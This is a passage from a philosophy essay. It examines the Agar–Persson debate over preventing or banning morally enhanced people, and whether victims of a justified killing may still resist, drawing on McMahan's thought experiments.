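It would have been safer for the million if the enhanced had never existed. In *Humanity's End*, Agar argued that people may prevent morally enhanced people from coming into existence, because the enhanced could harm the interests of the unenhanced. Persson (2012) objected in *Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?* that this overlooks the difference between permissible and impermissible harm. He claimed that only impermissible harm gives humans a reason to prevent enhanced people from existing,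 and that people whose enhancement includes moral enhancement are unlikely to cause it. Agar replied that the predictable harms could justify banning radical enhancement.

People can have a reason to avoid a harm that others are permitted to inflict. A baker has a reason to rent the empty shop next door before a better baker does, even though her rival would do nothing wrong by attracting her customers. If the villagers had heard about the raid a week earlier, they would have had an excellent reason to move.

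Persson might mean that permissible harm is never a good enough reason to prevent someone's existence. But a couple may decide against a third child to have more time for the two they have, even though a baby does nothing impermissible by needing attention. If nobody has a claim to be created, even a fairly modest reason can be enough for not creating someone.

A ban needs a stronger reason, because it stops other people from doing what they want. The baker may rent the shop herself, but she may not lock her rival out of it. Banning enhancement would frustrate people who wanted it and deprive everyone of whatever good the enhanced might have done. Agar therefore has to appeal to serious harms, and the deaths of a million people would certainly be serious enough.

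People can also have a moral reason to prevent permissible harm. Suppose a mayor takes a bribe to let an army store ammunition beside a village, knowing that the army's enemies will then be justified in bombing the depot. The bombers act rightly, but the mayor has wronged the villagers, and anyone who could have stopped him had a moral reason to do so. Similarly, McMahan holds the soldiers who threaten the 100 civilians primarily responsible for the danger to the neutral village. Agar can therefore accept that the enhanced would act permissibly and still object to creating them.

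In *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?*, Persson (2013) discusses Agar's stronger claim that a moderate risk of disaster makes it wrong not to try to prevent it. This would be a duty to prevent it, and having a reason to prevent something doesn't establish a duty to do so.

### What an overridden claim leaves behind

Even if the decision is right, the million may still be entitled to resist it. The raid overrides the villagers' right not to be killed, but doesn't destroy it. They haven't waived or forfeited that right, and on McMahan's view they may still jam the bomb doors. Overriding the right permits the bombers to attack, but doesn't require the villagers to cooperate. So Rakić's claim that people ought to act in accordance with the judgement of post-persons doesn't follow, even when that judgement is correct.

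Two people can even be justified in trying to kill each other. McMahan describes two prisoners in the Colosseum whose guards will kill them both unless they fight to the death. It is better that one survives than that both die, so each may try to win. McMahan denies that the bombers and the villagers are in this position, but the example shows that an attack and the resistance to it can both be justified.

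Whether a killing can be justified while the victim is still permitted to resist depends on what makes the killing right. If total utilitarianism justifies it, a woman who bolts her door to avoid being killed acts wrongly, because others lose more welfare than she keeps. The theory does not permit her to favor her own life. McMahan and Quong can permit her to hide because they accept rights and personal permissions, but someone who accepts these is unlikely to think that small gains justify killing her.

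In an emergency, when killing some people would save many others, the decision to kill them is therefore more likely to be both right and permissible for them to resist. If enough lives were at stake, though, the victims might have a duty not to resist.
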